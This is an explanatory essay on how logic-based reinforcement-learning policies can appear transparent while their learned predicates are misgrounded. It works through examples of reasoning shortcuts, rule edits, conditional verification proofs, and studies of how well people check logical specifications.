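# False transparency in logic-based reinforcement-learning policies with misgrounded learned predicates

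## Logic-based policies and what their predicates stand for

A logic-based policy chooses actions by applying readable if-then rules to statements about the current situation, such as "the player is left of the ladder". Researchers build these policies for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. They do so because people can inspect the rules, whereas nobody can read the reasons for an action from a neural network, the usual alternative. But other software has to decide at every step whether each statement is true. That software can be a few lines of hand-written code or a neural network. If it is a neural network that nobody has checked, the words in the rules may not mean what they appear to mean.

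A reinforcement-learning agent moves through a sequence of states. In a video game, the state is roughly everything on the screen. At each step the agent takes an action (left, right, jump), receives a number called the reward, and enters a new state. A policy maps each state to a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the standard setting, reward is the only feedback, and it indicates whether the agent's internal labels for things are correct only to the extent that wrong labels reduce it.

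The rules borrow their vocabulary from first-order logic. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as `left_of`; many papers call it a concept. Apply it to particular things and the result is an atom, `left_of(Player, Ladder)`. A rule joins atoms into a condition for acting. Here is one from an agent that Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, trained on the Atari game Kangaroo, where a kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey:

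`0.74 right(X) :- left_of(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder)`

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule is to go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor as it. X stands for the current frame and can be ignored here. The part before ":-" is the rule's head, and the part after it is the body. The 0.74 is the rule weight, which training adjusts and which sets how strongly the rule counts toward choosing its action.

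### One decision, step by step

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) describes NUDGE, a system that makes each decision in three stages: perceive, reason and act. The logic half of *BlendRL* works the same way.

The raw observation is typically a stack of recent video frames. An object detector turns it into a table with one row per object and columns for properties such as type, position and orientation. For their Atari experiments, both teams got this table from an existing extraction library.

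Next come the valuation functions. Each predicate has one, and it turns the relevant rows of the list into a truth value between 0 and 1. These values are soft, so 0.9 means something like "very nearly true", and what lies behind the number is just a formula. For the predicate `is_empty`, applied to the oxygen tank of a submarine in the game Seaquest, Shindo and colleagues suggest a function of the form

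sigmoid((x − a) / b)

where x is the oxygen level from 0 to 100, a and b are constants, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula is worth a second look. With a positive b, the truth value of `is_empty` goes up as the tank fills. Only a negative b makes the word fit.

Everything so far, from the observation to the truth values, belongs to the extractor. The rule layer takes over from there. To evaluate a rule it multiplies the truth values of the atoms in the body, which is a soft version of "and", and then multiplies the result by the rule weight. Where several rules lead to the same action, it combines their results with a soft version of "or":

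softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ · ln( exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ) )

For a small smoothing constant γ, this is close to the largest of the inputs. Each action now has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Every step in the rule layer is smooth, or "differentiable" in this literature, so a training algorithm can compute how a small change in any rule weight would shift the action probabilities and adjust the weight accordingly.

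The appendix to *BlendRL* works through one such pass with numbers. The atom `same_floor` has truth value 0.9, `on_ladder` has 0.3 and `right_of` has 0.8. Ignoring rule weights, the rule for going up gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the rule for going right gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A softmax over those two scores gives probabilities of about 0.39 and 0.61. However, the rule for going right needs `left_of`, and the 0.8 belongs to `right_of`. This is surely a typo and harmless to the paper, but it shows that the arithmetic is the same whichever predicate name is attached to the 0.8.

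Now consider an invented agent, small enough to compute by hand. It can jump or walk on, and it has two rules:

`jump :- near_enemy`
`jump :- near_fire`

Both rules have weight 0.8. No rule leads to walking, so walking keeps a score of 0. Let the truth value of each predicate be sigmoid((20 − d)/5), where d is the distance in pixels to the nearest enemy or the nearest fire. With an enemy 9 pixels away and a fire 31 pixels away, `near_enemy` is 0.90 and `near_fire` is 0.10. After weighting, the two rules contribute 0.72 and 0.08. The soft "or", with γ = 0.1, gives jumping a score of 0.72, and so

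P(jump) = exp(0.72) / (exp(0.72) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.67

That figure depends on how action scores are converted into probabilities as much as on the rules. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, used a different conversion. When the action scores add up to less than 1, every action gets an equal share of the shortfall on top of its own score. Under their formula, the same agent in the same state jumps with probability 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86. They considered this choice crucial for readable policies, because under plain normalisation an agent only has to keep the right action's score above the others and need not push its rule weights up to 1. A reader of `jump :- near_enemy` therefore cannot tell from the rule how often the agent jumps near an enemy, even if `near_enemy` means what its name suggests.

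### What people write and what training sets

Jiang and Luo tested their system, NLRL, on toy problems that involved stacking blocks or crossing a small grid beside a cliff. They wrote the state encoder by hand, so an atom such as `on(a, b)` was simply true or false. Training set the weights on candidate rules generated from general templates, and it also produced new predicates. The trained policy for stacking used four of these, `pred1` to `pred4`, and Jiang and Luo had to work out afterwards what they stood for. `pred2(X)` was true of blocks lying directly on the floor, and `pred3(X)` was true of the top block in a column at least two blocks high. They could state the condition for `pred1` but saw no meaningful interpretation of it. Anyone can still repeat this analysis, because each invented predicate is defined in terms of other predicates and the chain of definitions ends in hand-written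 atoms.

Delfosse and colleagues counted such invented predicates as a defect that makes policies hard to interpret, and NUDGE does without them. People supply the predicates along with their valuation functions. A search then proposes candidate rules, using a trained neural policy as its guide, and reward sets the weights. On GetOut, a game about fetching a key and reaching a door while dodging an enemy, this produced the rule

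`0.574 jump(X) :- closeby(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy)`

which Delfosse and colleagues read as "jump when the enemy is close". The 0.574 is not a probability of jumping. NUDGE fills a fixed number of slots with rules, the candidates for a slot compete through a softmax, and 0.574 is this rule's share of one slot.

Supplied predicates have more readable names than invented ones, which makes readers less likely to check their definitions. A reader has to look up `pred3` to understand it, but may read `closeby` without ever learning that it has a definition.

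*BlendRL* gave GPT-4o a description of each game and some sample rules from NUDGE, and had it write the predicates, the rules and the Python code of the valuation functions. Training adjusted the rule weights and a neural policy that makes some of the decisions alongside the rules. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same people, presents a system that learns predicate meanings from reward, and describes NLRL, NUDGE and *BlendRL* as relying on manually specified ones. "Manually" is not quite accurate for code that GPT-4o wrote, but reward did not change how a state predicate gets its truth value in any of the three older systems. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021), from a different line of work, moved the learnable weights from whole rules onto the predicates inside them, but also took the input predicates as given.

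Code written by a language model is at least readable, and reading it can reveal mistakes. In the listing that *BlendRL* prints, the function behind `close_by` computes the distance between two objects and passes it to a sigmoid. Because a sigmoid increases with its input, the truth value for two clearly detected objects is 0.5 when they touch and nearly 1 when they are far apart. The function for `on_ladder` compares only horizontal positions, so a player two floors below a ladder counts as being on it. The rule for climbing compensates by also requiring `same_floor`, but a new rule that used `on_ladder` without that condition would be wrong in such cases.

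The agent nevertheless scored about 12,600 in Kangaroo, compared with a human reference score of about 2,700. The code that ran may have differed from the printed listing, or the neural policy may have made up for the fault, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Name, role and meaning

When reading `jump :- near_enemy`, it is easy to confuse four things about the predicate. The first is its name, a string that a person or a language model chose. The second is its role, which is to appear in the body of one rule, with weight 0.8, and raise the score of jumping. The third is the set of states in which it is actually true. The extractor determines this set, and an outsider can discover it only by examining or testing the extractor. The fourth is the set of states in which the designer meant it to be true.

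The calculation uses the predicate's role and its actual truth values, but not its name. Replacing `near_enemy` with `p17` everywhere therefore changes no action probability in any state.

The name does not specify the designer's intention either. Shindo and colleagues observe in *GRAIL* that "left of" should be true in different states in different games. In Kangaroo the player must also be on the ladder's platform, while in Seaquest the diver's height doesn't matter. The printed *BlendRL* code for `left_of` includes a factor for being on the same level, presumably on purpose, so a reader who knows only the name would get its value wrong whenever the player is on another floor. An auditor therefore needs a written definition of the intended states, in terms of positions and distances, before checking whether the predicate matches them.

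Grounding is the link between a predicate and the states of the world in which it is true. The word comes from the symbol grounding problem, which Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe as the problem of connecting low-level perceptual data with abstract concepts. A misgrounded predicate is true in different states from those its name leads a reader to expect. If truth values are soft, a predicate counts as true above some cut-off, such as 0.5. Hardly any learned predicate will match its name in every state, so in practice misgrounding is a matter of degree. It also matters where the mismatches occur, since an error does less harm in states the agent never reaches than when an enemy is directly ahead.

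False transparency occurs when people appear to understand a policy because its rules are readable, but the meaning of its predicates is unverified or wrong. The definition includes unverified predicates because a reader who has not checked them has no grounds for confidence in them, even if they all happen to be well grounded.

People assume that a predicate's name matches its meaning largely out of habit. In an ordinary logic program the two do match, because the programmer who picks the name also writes the facts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a program for adding two digits, with ten predicates for the left digit and ten for the right. If a neural network supplies the truth values and is trained with only the sums as feedback, it may well use the first ten predicates for the right digit and still get the sums right. The worry about names is much older than these systems.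 In 1976, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for the habit of giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and warned that such names mislead the programmer most.

### Why reading the rules is not enough

The case against relying on the rules alone can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

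1. The readable part of a logic-based policy is its rule layer, which maps truth values to action probabilities.
2. The truth values come from the extractor, so what the policy does in a state depends on the rule layer and the extractor together.
3. Two extractors can give different truth values in the same state while the rule layer, names included, stays the same character for character.
4. Therefore reading the rule layer alone does not tell anyone what the policy does in a given state.

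The third premise carries most of the weight, and the invented agent shows that it holds. Reverse the sign inside the valuation function for `near_enemy`, so that its truth value rises with distance as in the printed `close_by`. The enemy 9 pixels away now gives 0.10 where it used to give 0.90, and the probability of jumping drops from 0.67 to 0.54. Move the enemy out to 31 pixels and the probability climbs back to 0.67. This agent prefers to jump at distant enemies, and its two rules are identical to those of the sensible one. (The drop stops at 0.54 because no rule leads to walking, so with both predicates low the agent comes close to tossing a coin. Jiang and Luo found a similar gap in their stacking policy, which has no useful rule for the case where every block is on the floor and has to fall back on random moves.)

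A different fault does not change the agent's behaviour. If we restore the sign and swap the two valuation functions, `near_enemy` responds to fires and `near_fire` responds to enemies, so both predicates are misgrounded. But the two rules have the same weight and the same action, so the swap does not change the probability of jumping in any state. This is a small case of a reasoning shortcut, an unintended meaning for the predicates that still yields the right outputs. It causes harm when someone relies on the predicates' names. For example, if the next level of the game has no fires, an engineer might delete `jump :- near_fire` as unnecessary, and the agent would no longer jump when an enemy comes close.

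The basic argument has already been made about simpler models. Zachary Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a model can be transparent part by part only if its inputs are individually interpretable. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) concluded from their work on real applications that models are only as interpretable as their features, and that even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its features are obscure. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) come closest to making the argument for systems that join neural networks to logic, in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They write that an explanation that traces a decision through the rules is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not by itself explain how the neural component produced its symbols. They would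 call such systems interpretable by design provided that the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts.

The rules are still informative when a predicate's name doesn't match what it detects. Whatever `near_enemy` responds to, a reader can see from the rules that a high value makes the invented agent more likely to jump. If the policy is made only of rules, the reader also knows that nothing outside the listed predicates can affect the choice of action. That is more than anyone can learn by reading an ordinary network. Delfosse and colleagues say that humans can fully understand the rules in NUDGE's policies, which is defensible if the predicates are hand-made and the reader has also checked the valuation functions. For NLRL's block atoms, this check takes a minute. The concern about misleading names is strongest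 when the valuation function is learned, because the name then reflects only what someone hoped the network would learn, and there is no short definition to check it against.

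## How readable rules mislead the person checking them

People usually read the rules of a logic-based policy for a practical purpose, such as explaining why the agent acted as it did, changing a rule, or proving that the agent will never do a particular thing. A misgrounded predicate can spoil any of these uses, even if the agent has made no mistakes in tests so far.

Marconato and colleagues use a self-driving car to show how. Their example simplifies a task built on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images that come with the correct driving action. The extractor is a neural network whose predicates include `pedestrian` and `red_light`. The car follows two rules, and drives on if neither applies:

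`stop :- pedestrian`
`stop :- red_light`

This car learns from correct answers instead of reward, but the feedback is just as limited because training checks only whether the car stopped. As with `near_enemy` and `near_fire` in the invented agent, the car's two predicates lead to the same action, so a network that mixes them up can still get every decision right.

The extractor can confuse pedestrians and red lights in more than one way. A swapped extractor makes `pedestrian` true at red lights and `red_light` true when someone is on the road. A merged extractor makes `red_light` true in both cases and, in this example, never makes `pedestrian` true. With the two rules above, a car with either extractor stops and goes exactly as a car with correct predicates would.

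### Explaining an action

Suppose the car stops for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights. The software explains the stop by displaying the rule that applied, which with either faulty extractor is the rule about `red_light`. Marconato and colleagues call this explanation misleading because it does not reflect the input at all. It still correctly describes the computation, since the truth value of `red_light` was high and caused the stop.

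Numbers don't help to tell the cases apart. In one of Marconato and colleagues' examples, the extractor gives `red_light` a probability of 0.9 and `pedestrian` a probability of 0.2. If we treat the two as independent, the probability of stopping is

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

Setting `red_light` to zero would lower the probability of stopping from 0.92 to 0.2, while setting `pedestrian` to zero would lower it only to 0.9. Any sensible method for identifying the decisive predicate will therefore choose `red_light`. If we swap the predicates and show the car the same image, the probability of stopping is still 0.92, but the decisive predicate is now `pedestrian`, and the explanation refers to a person who isn't there.

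Someone who sees the image next to the explanation may notice the mismatch, but a log of explanations gives them nothing to compare. If an auditor uses the log to count how often the car stops for pedestrians, the merged extractor will make the count zero, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the car met no pedestrians or that it ignores them. The image doesn't help either if it contains both a pedestrian and a red light, because "red light" is then a plausible reason to stop.

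### Editing a rule

Now suppose a company wants to use the same software in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. An engineer changes the second rule:

`stop :- pedestrian`
`stop :- red_light, not emergency`

The edit is right as worded, but Marconato and colleagues point out that a car that confuses the two predicates will now go when there are pedestrians on the road. The table shows the possible scenes, assuming that `emergency` itself is reliable (it could come from a switch on the dashboard).

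| Scene | Original rules, any of the extractors | Emergency, correct predicates | Emergency, swapped | Emergency, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | **go** | **go** |
| Red light only | stop | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

The merged ambulance doesn't stop for anything. The swapped ambulance drives at pedestrians unless the light is also red, and it waits at empty crossings with its siren on.

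Both faults were present before the engineer edited the rules. The original rules treated the two predicates alike, so confusing them made no difference, but the new rules treat them differently. A perfect test record under the old rules is therefore no evidence that the car will behave well under the new ones. An auditor who approves an edit because "the perception part hasn't changed" is mistaken, because that part contains the faults.

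Retraining after an edit can make things worse. In another of Marconato and colleagues' examples, the engineers add a predicate for stop signs and a rule to stop at them, then train the car further. The extractor, whose `red_light` predicate is already corrupt, may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

Marconato and colleagues credit systems of this kind with accurate predictions, outputs that comply with the rules, predicates that can be reused in new tasks, and interpretability. Reasoning shortcuts damage reuse and interpretability but not compliance or accuracy on the original task. Compliance means little here, though, because the rules depend on the learned predicate `pedestrian`. When the swapped ambulance drives at a pedestrian, `pedestrian` is false, so the ambulance is still complying with its rules.

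### Proving a property

Formal verification means trying to prove that a system has some property in every situation it could meet, not just those somebody tests. Readable rules can make this very easy. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians, or in terms of the predicates, that `pedestrian` implies stopping. The rules contain three predicates, so there are eight combinations of truth values. `pedestrian` is true in four of them, and the first rule stops the ambulance in all four. This proof is correct, but the same proof also holds for the swapped ambulance, which drives at pedestrians.

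*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes the classical model of a system used in verification, which consists of states, actions, the possible transitions between states, a set of starting states, a list of basic true-or-false propositions, and a labelling function that assigns to each state the propositions that are true in it. The properties to prove are formulas about sequences of these labels. In the paper's example, a robot moves around an office building, and the propositions concern which room it is in and whether the conference room is busy. Whoever draws the map also decides the labels, so the meaning of "in the break room" is not in doubt. When a policy uses learned predicates, the extractor assigns the labels, so the auditor's proof is about whatever the extractor outputs.

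Write P(s) for the extractor's verdict that there is a pedestrian in state s, and P\*(s) for there really being one.

- Proved: for every s, if P(s) then the ambulance stops.
- Wanted: for every s, if P\*(s) then the ambulance stops.

Extending the proof from the learned predicate to actual pedestrians requires an extra premise, that P\*(s) implies P(s), meaning the extractor never misses a pedestrian. This premise is about grounding, so further reasoning about the rules can't establish it. Every proof over predicates is conditional in this way. The merged extractor fails the condition so badly that the proved statement is empty, because `pedestrian` is never true and so nothing can violate the statement.

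The guarantee that the ambulance stops for pedestrians does not require perfect grounding. If `pedestrian` is also true for postboxes, the ambulance will stop for some postboxes, but the guarantee still holds. False alarms matter when a predicate appears in the conclusion of a property instead of its condition. For example, suppose the property is that the ambulance passes a red light only in an emergency. The rules guarantee that if `red_light` is true and the ambulance goes, `emergency` is true. For this to hold for actual lights and emergencies, the extractor must not miss red lights, and `emergency` must not be true when there is no emergency. An auditor can therefore tell from the property which kind of error to worry about for each predicate.

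If the extractor misses 2% of the frames containing a pedestrian, the proof covers only the other 98%. In the missed frames, the ambulance may stop for some other reason, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, offer a partial way out. They start from a network that steers a car directly from camera images and the property that the car must slow down when a stop sign appears. Nobody can write "a stop sign appears" as a formula about pixels, and if somebody could, there would be no need to train a detector. Xie and colleagues let a second neural network, which they call a specification network, stand in for the phrase. If f is the driving network and g is a network trained to recognise stop signs, the property becomes

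if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Software then translates both networks into constraints, neuron by neuron, and a solver searches for an image x that breaks the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for all possible images. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample.

Grounding depends on where g comes from. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from the network under test, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, might supply reference networks. The same method could test the extra premise in the ambulance proof, by checking that the extractor's value for `pedestrian` is above 0.5 whenever an independent detector finds a pedestrian.

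But g is itself a named, learned predicate. If it misses people in wheelchairs, the proof doesn't cover them, and if the policy's extractor misses them too, the solver need not produce a counterexample. If the specification network always output "no", every property of this form would pass. The proof therefore still depends on a detector, though one that detects only one thing. Someone still has to test that detector, but this is a real gain because other people can test it separately and reuse it.

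Xie and colleagues ran small experiments on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with the signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels and networks of a few dozen neurons. For each class of image, they trained a specification network and used a solver to check whether the main classifier gave the right class whenever the specification network recognised that class. The solver proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digits, it ran out of time once and found a counterexample in every other case.

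For an audit, the counterexamples may be more useful than the proofs. If the image is recognizable, a person can look at it and decide which network is wrong. When Xie and colleagues verified a property of the digit classifier over all possible inputs, the counterexamples were often random noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical data, and restricted the search to images it could reproduce well. The resulting counterexamples were much closer to real digits.

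### Taking the names away

Drew McDermott's 1976 essay on "wishful mnemonics", *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, offers a simple test for this kind of self-deception. A programmer who has named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes in it, McDermott wrote in a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023). Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, a program which states that happiness is a state of mind. When STATE-OF-MIND is renamed, the statement becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which in McDermott's words "looks much more dubious". *Truly Part of You* then replaces the remaining names and observes that nobody could now work out whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

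Applied to the ambulance, the test gives

`stop :- p1`
`stop :- p2, not p3`

A reader can still see that p1 always stops the ambulance and that p2 stops it unless p3 is true, but the words for people, lights and emergencies are gone. The action can keep its name because `stop` is wired to the brakes and an engineer can check the wiring. In the Kangaroo rule from *BlendRL*, `Player` and `Ladder` would have to be replaced along with `left_of`, since they depend on an object detector.

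The renaming test measures how much of a reader's understanding came from the predicate names, which for the ambulance is nearly all of it. It does not detect misgrounding, because the correct ambulance and the swapped one still have identical rules after renaming. Auditors could also start from the renamed rules and restore each name only after someone has checked the predicate behind it.

Names can also mislead people about results. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks, where high scores on tests named after reading or question answering led to headlines about computers that read better than people. A verification report with the line "pedestrian safety: proved" can lead readers to the same mistake. Under the renaming test, the line becomes "p1 implies stop: proved", which few people would read as a claim about pedestrian safety.

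### How well people check rules

The swapped ambulance would mislead even someone who reasons perfectly about logic, and most people don't. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about quantities over time, such as "the robot's distance from the flag falls below 1 within the next 30 steps". Participants saw the map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether some plan could meet it and still lose.

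The 62 participants judged 30 cases each and got 13.6 right on average (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants approved specifications more often than they rejected them, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed a loss. For an auditor, wrongly approving a specification is the more serious error. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they had found one winning plan, although the question was about all plans.

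Participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were highly confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Familiarity correlated modestly with better scores (0.28). Translating the formulas into indented English made no significant difference, although participants preferred it, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem.

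Siu and colleagues also looked at how researchers support claims that temporal logic makes systems interpretable. Of the 25 relevant papers they found from 2012 to 2022, only three cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

Auditors who write their own properties can also get the formulas wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic, an older relative of the language in the capture-the-flag study. The project began after a colloquium speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed. The 29 researchers in the study all had some previous exposure to the logic, but they made errors similar to the students'. Errors were most common when people translated an English sentence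 into a formula, which is what an auditor does before trying to prove a property.

Making people work harder did not help much. In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 participants to judge whether specifications for a similar game were valid or invalid. Some had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before they could approve it, or one losing path before they could reject it. Some of these participants also got feedback on whether their paths met the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 62% for the group that drew nothing, 66% for the group that drew paths without feedback, and 67% for the group that also got feedback. These differences were not significant, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

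When a specification was invalid, participants who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it than those who judged it correctly. So they had understood the constraints but still reached the wrong verdict, perhaps because they took three winning paths as stronger evidence than they were. A specification's actual validity did not significantly predict whether participants judged it correctly in this study, so the tendency to approve in the earlier study may depend on the task's setup.

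*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tests whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula with its numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two features of the apartment or all eight. The predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation could affect the results.

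People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But when it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high, because it added $350,000 per bathroom, they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see the formula. A second experiment with lower prices found the same effect. The effect did not appear in a third, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and it essentially vanished in a fourth when the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that seeing the formula overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd combination of rooms. If that is right, it would help an auditor to write down what a policy should do in a few unusual states before reading its rules.

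These studies bear on misgrounding only indirectly, because the words in them meant what they appeared to mean. A robot described as near the flag in the specification was near it, and a count of three bathrooms was accurate. None of the studies therefore measures how often a misgrounded predicate would mislead auditors. An experiment could measure this by showing two groups the same rules, attaching one group's rules to a swapped extractor, and asking both groups to predict what the agent will do after an edit.

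The 45% should not be carried over to logic-based policies either, because judging every possible plan under a nested temporal formula is much harder than reading `jump :- near_enemy`. I expect people would do better with short rules on a test of pure reading, but a rule that is easy to read can still contain a predicate with the wrong name. The studies do weaken the usual defence of readable rules, that a careful person would notice a fault. People in these experiments missed faults that were shown on the screen, and the fault in a misgrounded predicate is not visible there.

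### What readable structure is still good for

Defenders of logic-based policies can reply that readable rules narrow down where to look, even when the predicates' names are wrong. In the renamed ambulance rules, for example, p1 is the only thing that can stop the vehicle in an emergency, so the auditor most urgently needs to find out what makes p1 true. In practice, readable structure also helped researchers discover that an agent playing the Atari game Pong was following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

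The rules also show how much grounding a particular use requires. The original driving rules work as long as at least one of the two predicates is true whenever there is a reason to stop and both are false otherwise. The driving is the same regardless of which predicate responds to people and which to lights. But the distinction matters for explaining a stop, and after the ambulance edit it also affects pedestrians' safety.

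This advantage depends on the rules being the whole policy, which they are not in *BlendRL*, and on someone following up the questions the rules raise. Software could do part of this follow-up. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically generating borderline cases, in which the agent only just meets its specification, and showing them to the person checking the policy. For the ambulance, the cases to generate first are emergencies with someone on the road and no red light, because both faulty extractors send it forward in those scenes.

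## Tracing each predicate to what computes it

An audit of a logic-based policy can start with a table that has one row for every predicate in the rules. Each row records who chose the predicate's name, what computes its truth value, what trained that computation (if anything did), and what evidence there is that the result matches the name. The rules contain none of this information, so the auditor has to look for it in the source code, the training scripts and the documentation.

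For p1 in the renamed ambulance rules, an engineer chose the name `pedestrian`, and a neural network trained on correct stop-or-go decisions computes the value from camera images. The only evidence that the name fits the value is the car's driving record, which would be the same with a swapped extractor. Filling in this row shows only that nobody has checked whether p1 is misgrounded.

### Code that reads the game's memory

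Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) released *OCAtari*, a library that reads the objects in an Atari game from the 128 bytes of memory in the simulated console, so an agent doesn't need to look at the screen. To find the relevant bytes, they had people and programs play while a simple colour-based detector tracked the objects on the screen, then looked for bytes that changed along with the objects' positions. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched what moved. Some games needed more decoding than others. In Kangaroo, for example, the player's position depends on several bytes, and the height is stored as a category.

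A predicate such as `left_of` can be a line of arithmetic on two positions decoded from memory. It needs no training and anyone can read the code, but the decoding can still be wrong. Delfosse and colleagues compared the memory reader with their colour-based detector and counted an object as correct if the two programs placed its centre within 5 pixels of each other. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported objects that are right with the share of real objects found, averaged about 94% over seven games. A mistake common to both programs would not lower this score, and the same team wrote both.

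Some of the disagreement is deliberate. The memory reader keeps track of objects that blink or pass behind others, and it can keep listing objects that disappear from the screen after the player dies, so `near_enemy` could be true of an invisible enemy. Whether that is an error depends on the predicate's written definition. If engineers replace the memory reader with a camera, the predicate's output will change in exactly these cases, although its name and formula stay the same.

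*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents built on this library. People wrote general functions for distance, speed, colour and a few other relations. A neural policy learned to play from the resulting numbers, and an algorithm then converted the policy into a decision tree. In the game Skiing, one branch steers right if the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. People wrote the distance function in this predicate, but the tree-fitting algorithm set the 15-pixel cut-off. The cut-off is visible in this rule, but it would be hidden if the rule used a predicate called `far_from_flag`.

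Turning numbers into predicates takes judgement outside games too. In *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, Graf and Emami (2024) worked on controllers for heating and cooling buildings and found the mapping from raw simulation data to logical predicates "non-trivial". In one of their model types, training can also change the connectives. In their example, a gate starts as "cold and rainy", but after training its output no longer depends on "rainy". The inventory for such a policy needs a row for "and", because training can change what it computes.

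### Code on top of a learned detector

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) keeps the hand-written relations of SCoBots but replaces the memory reader with a detector learned from images. A network learns to rebuild each frame from separate objects and a background, with extra training signals from motion. For each object, it produces a position and a list of numbers describing the object's appearance. A clustering algorithm sorts those lists into as many groups as the game has relevant object types.

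The groups get names only after this step, from the OCAtari-labelled examples closest to their centres. `Player` therefore means "belongs to the group whose centre lay closest to examples of the player". In Skiing, the detector put many trees into that group, so the function for the distance between `Player` and a flag can be correct and still return the distance between a tree and a flag.

An inventory row that describes `left_of` as "hand-written, no training" is accurate about the function but omits the trained network it depends on. The auditor should add a row for every object type that the predicates take as input.

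Missed objects cause a subtler problem. When the detector of Grandien and colleagues misses an object, every relation involving that object is zero. For a distance, zero normally means two objects are in the same place. In Pong, the detector had trouble finding the ball, and each time it missed the ball, the distance from the paddle to the ball became zero.

The way the software handles a missed detection can change how the invented agent with the rule `jump :- near_enemy` behaves. With an enemy 9 pixels away and a fire 31 pixels away, the agent jumped with probability 0.67. If the detector misses the enemy and the software fills in a distance of zero, `near_enemy` rises to 0.98 and the probability of jumping rises to 0.69. If the software instead sets the predicate itself to zero, the probability of jumping falls to 0.53. Filling in a distance of zero also makes the agent behave as if it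 were touching an enemy when there is no enemy in the level. The choice between these conventions may be a single line of code far from the rules.

Detection errors lowered some scores far more than others. In Boxing (maximum 100), the best rule-based agent scored 91.2 with true object positions and 51.8 with detected ones. In Pong (maximum 21), the best scores were 15.0 and 14.4, but when Grandien and colleagues used a smaller network for the policy behind the rules, the scores were 10.6 and −3.8. Each figure is an average over only five games. Each agent trained and played with the same source of objects, so it could learn to work around a faulty detector, which helps its score but makes its predicates harder to interpret. If a distance of zero usually means that the ball is missing, the policy may learn to treat it that way, while a reader will still take it to mean contact.

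In the SCoBots experiments, Delfosse and colleagues tested this problem by adding a 5% chance of misdetection and random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, those agents were the neural versions, not the readable decision trees, so the result doesn't show that the trees are equally robust.

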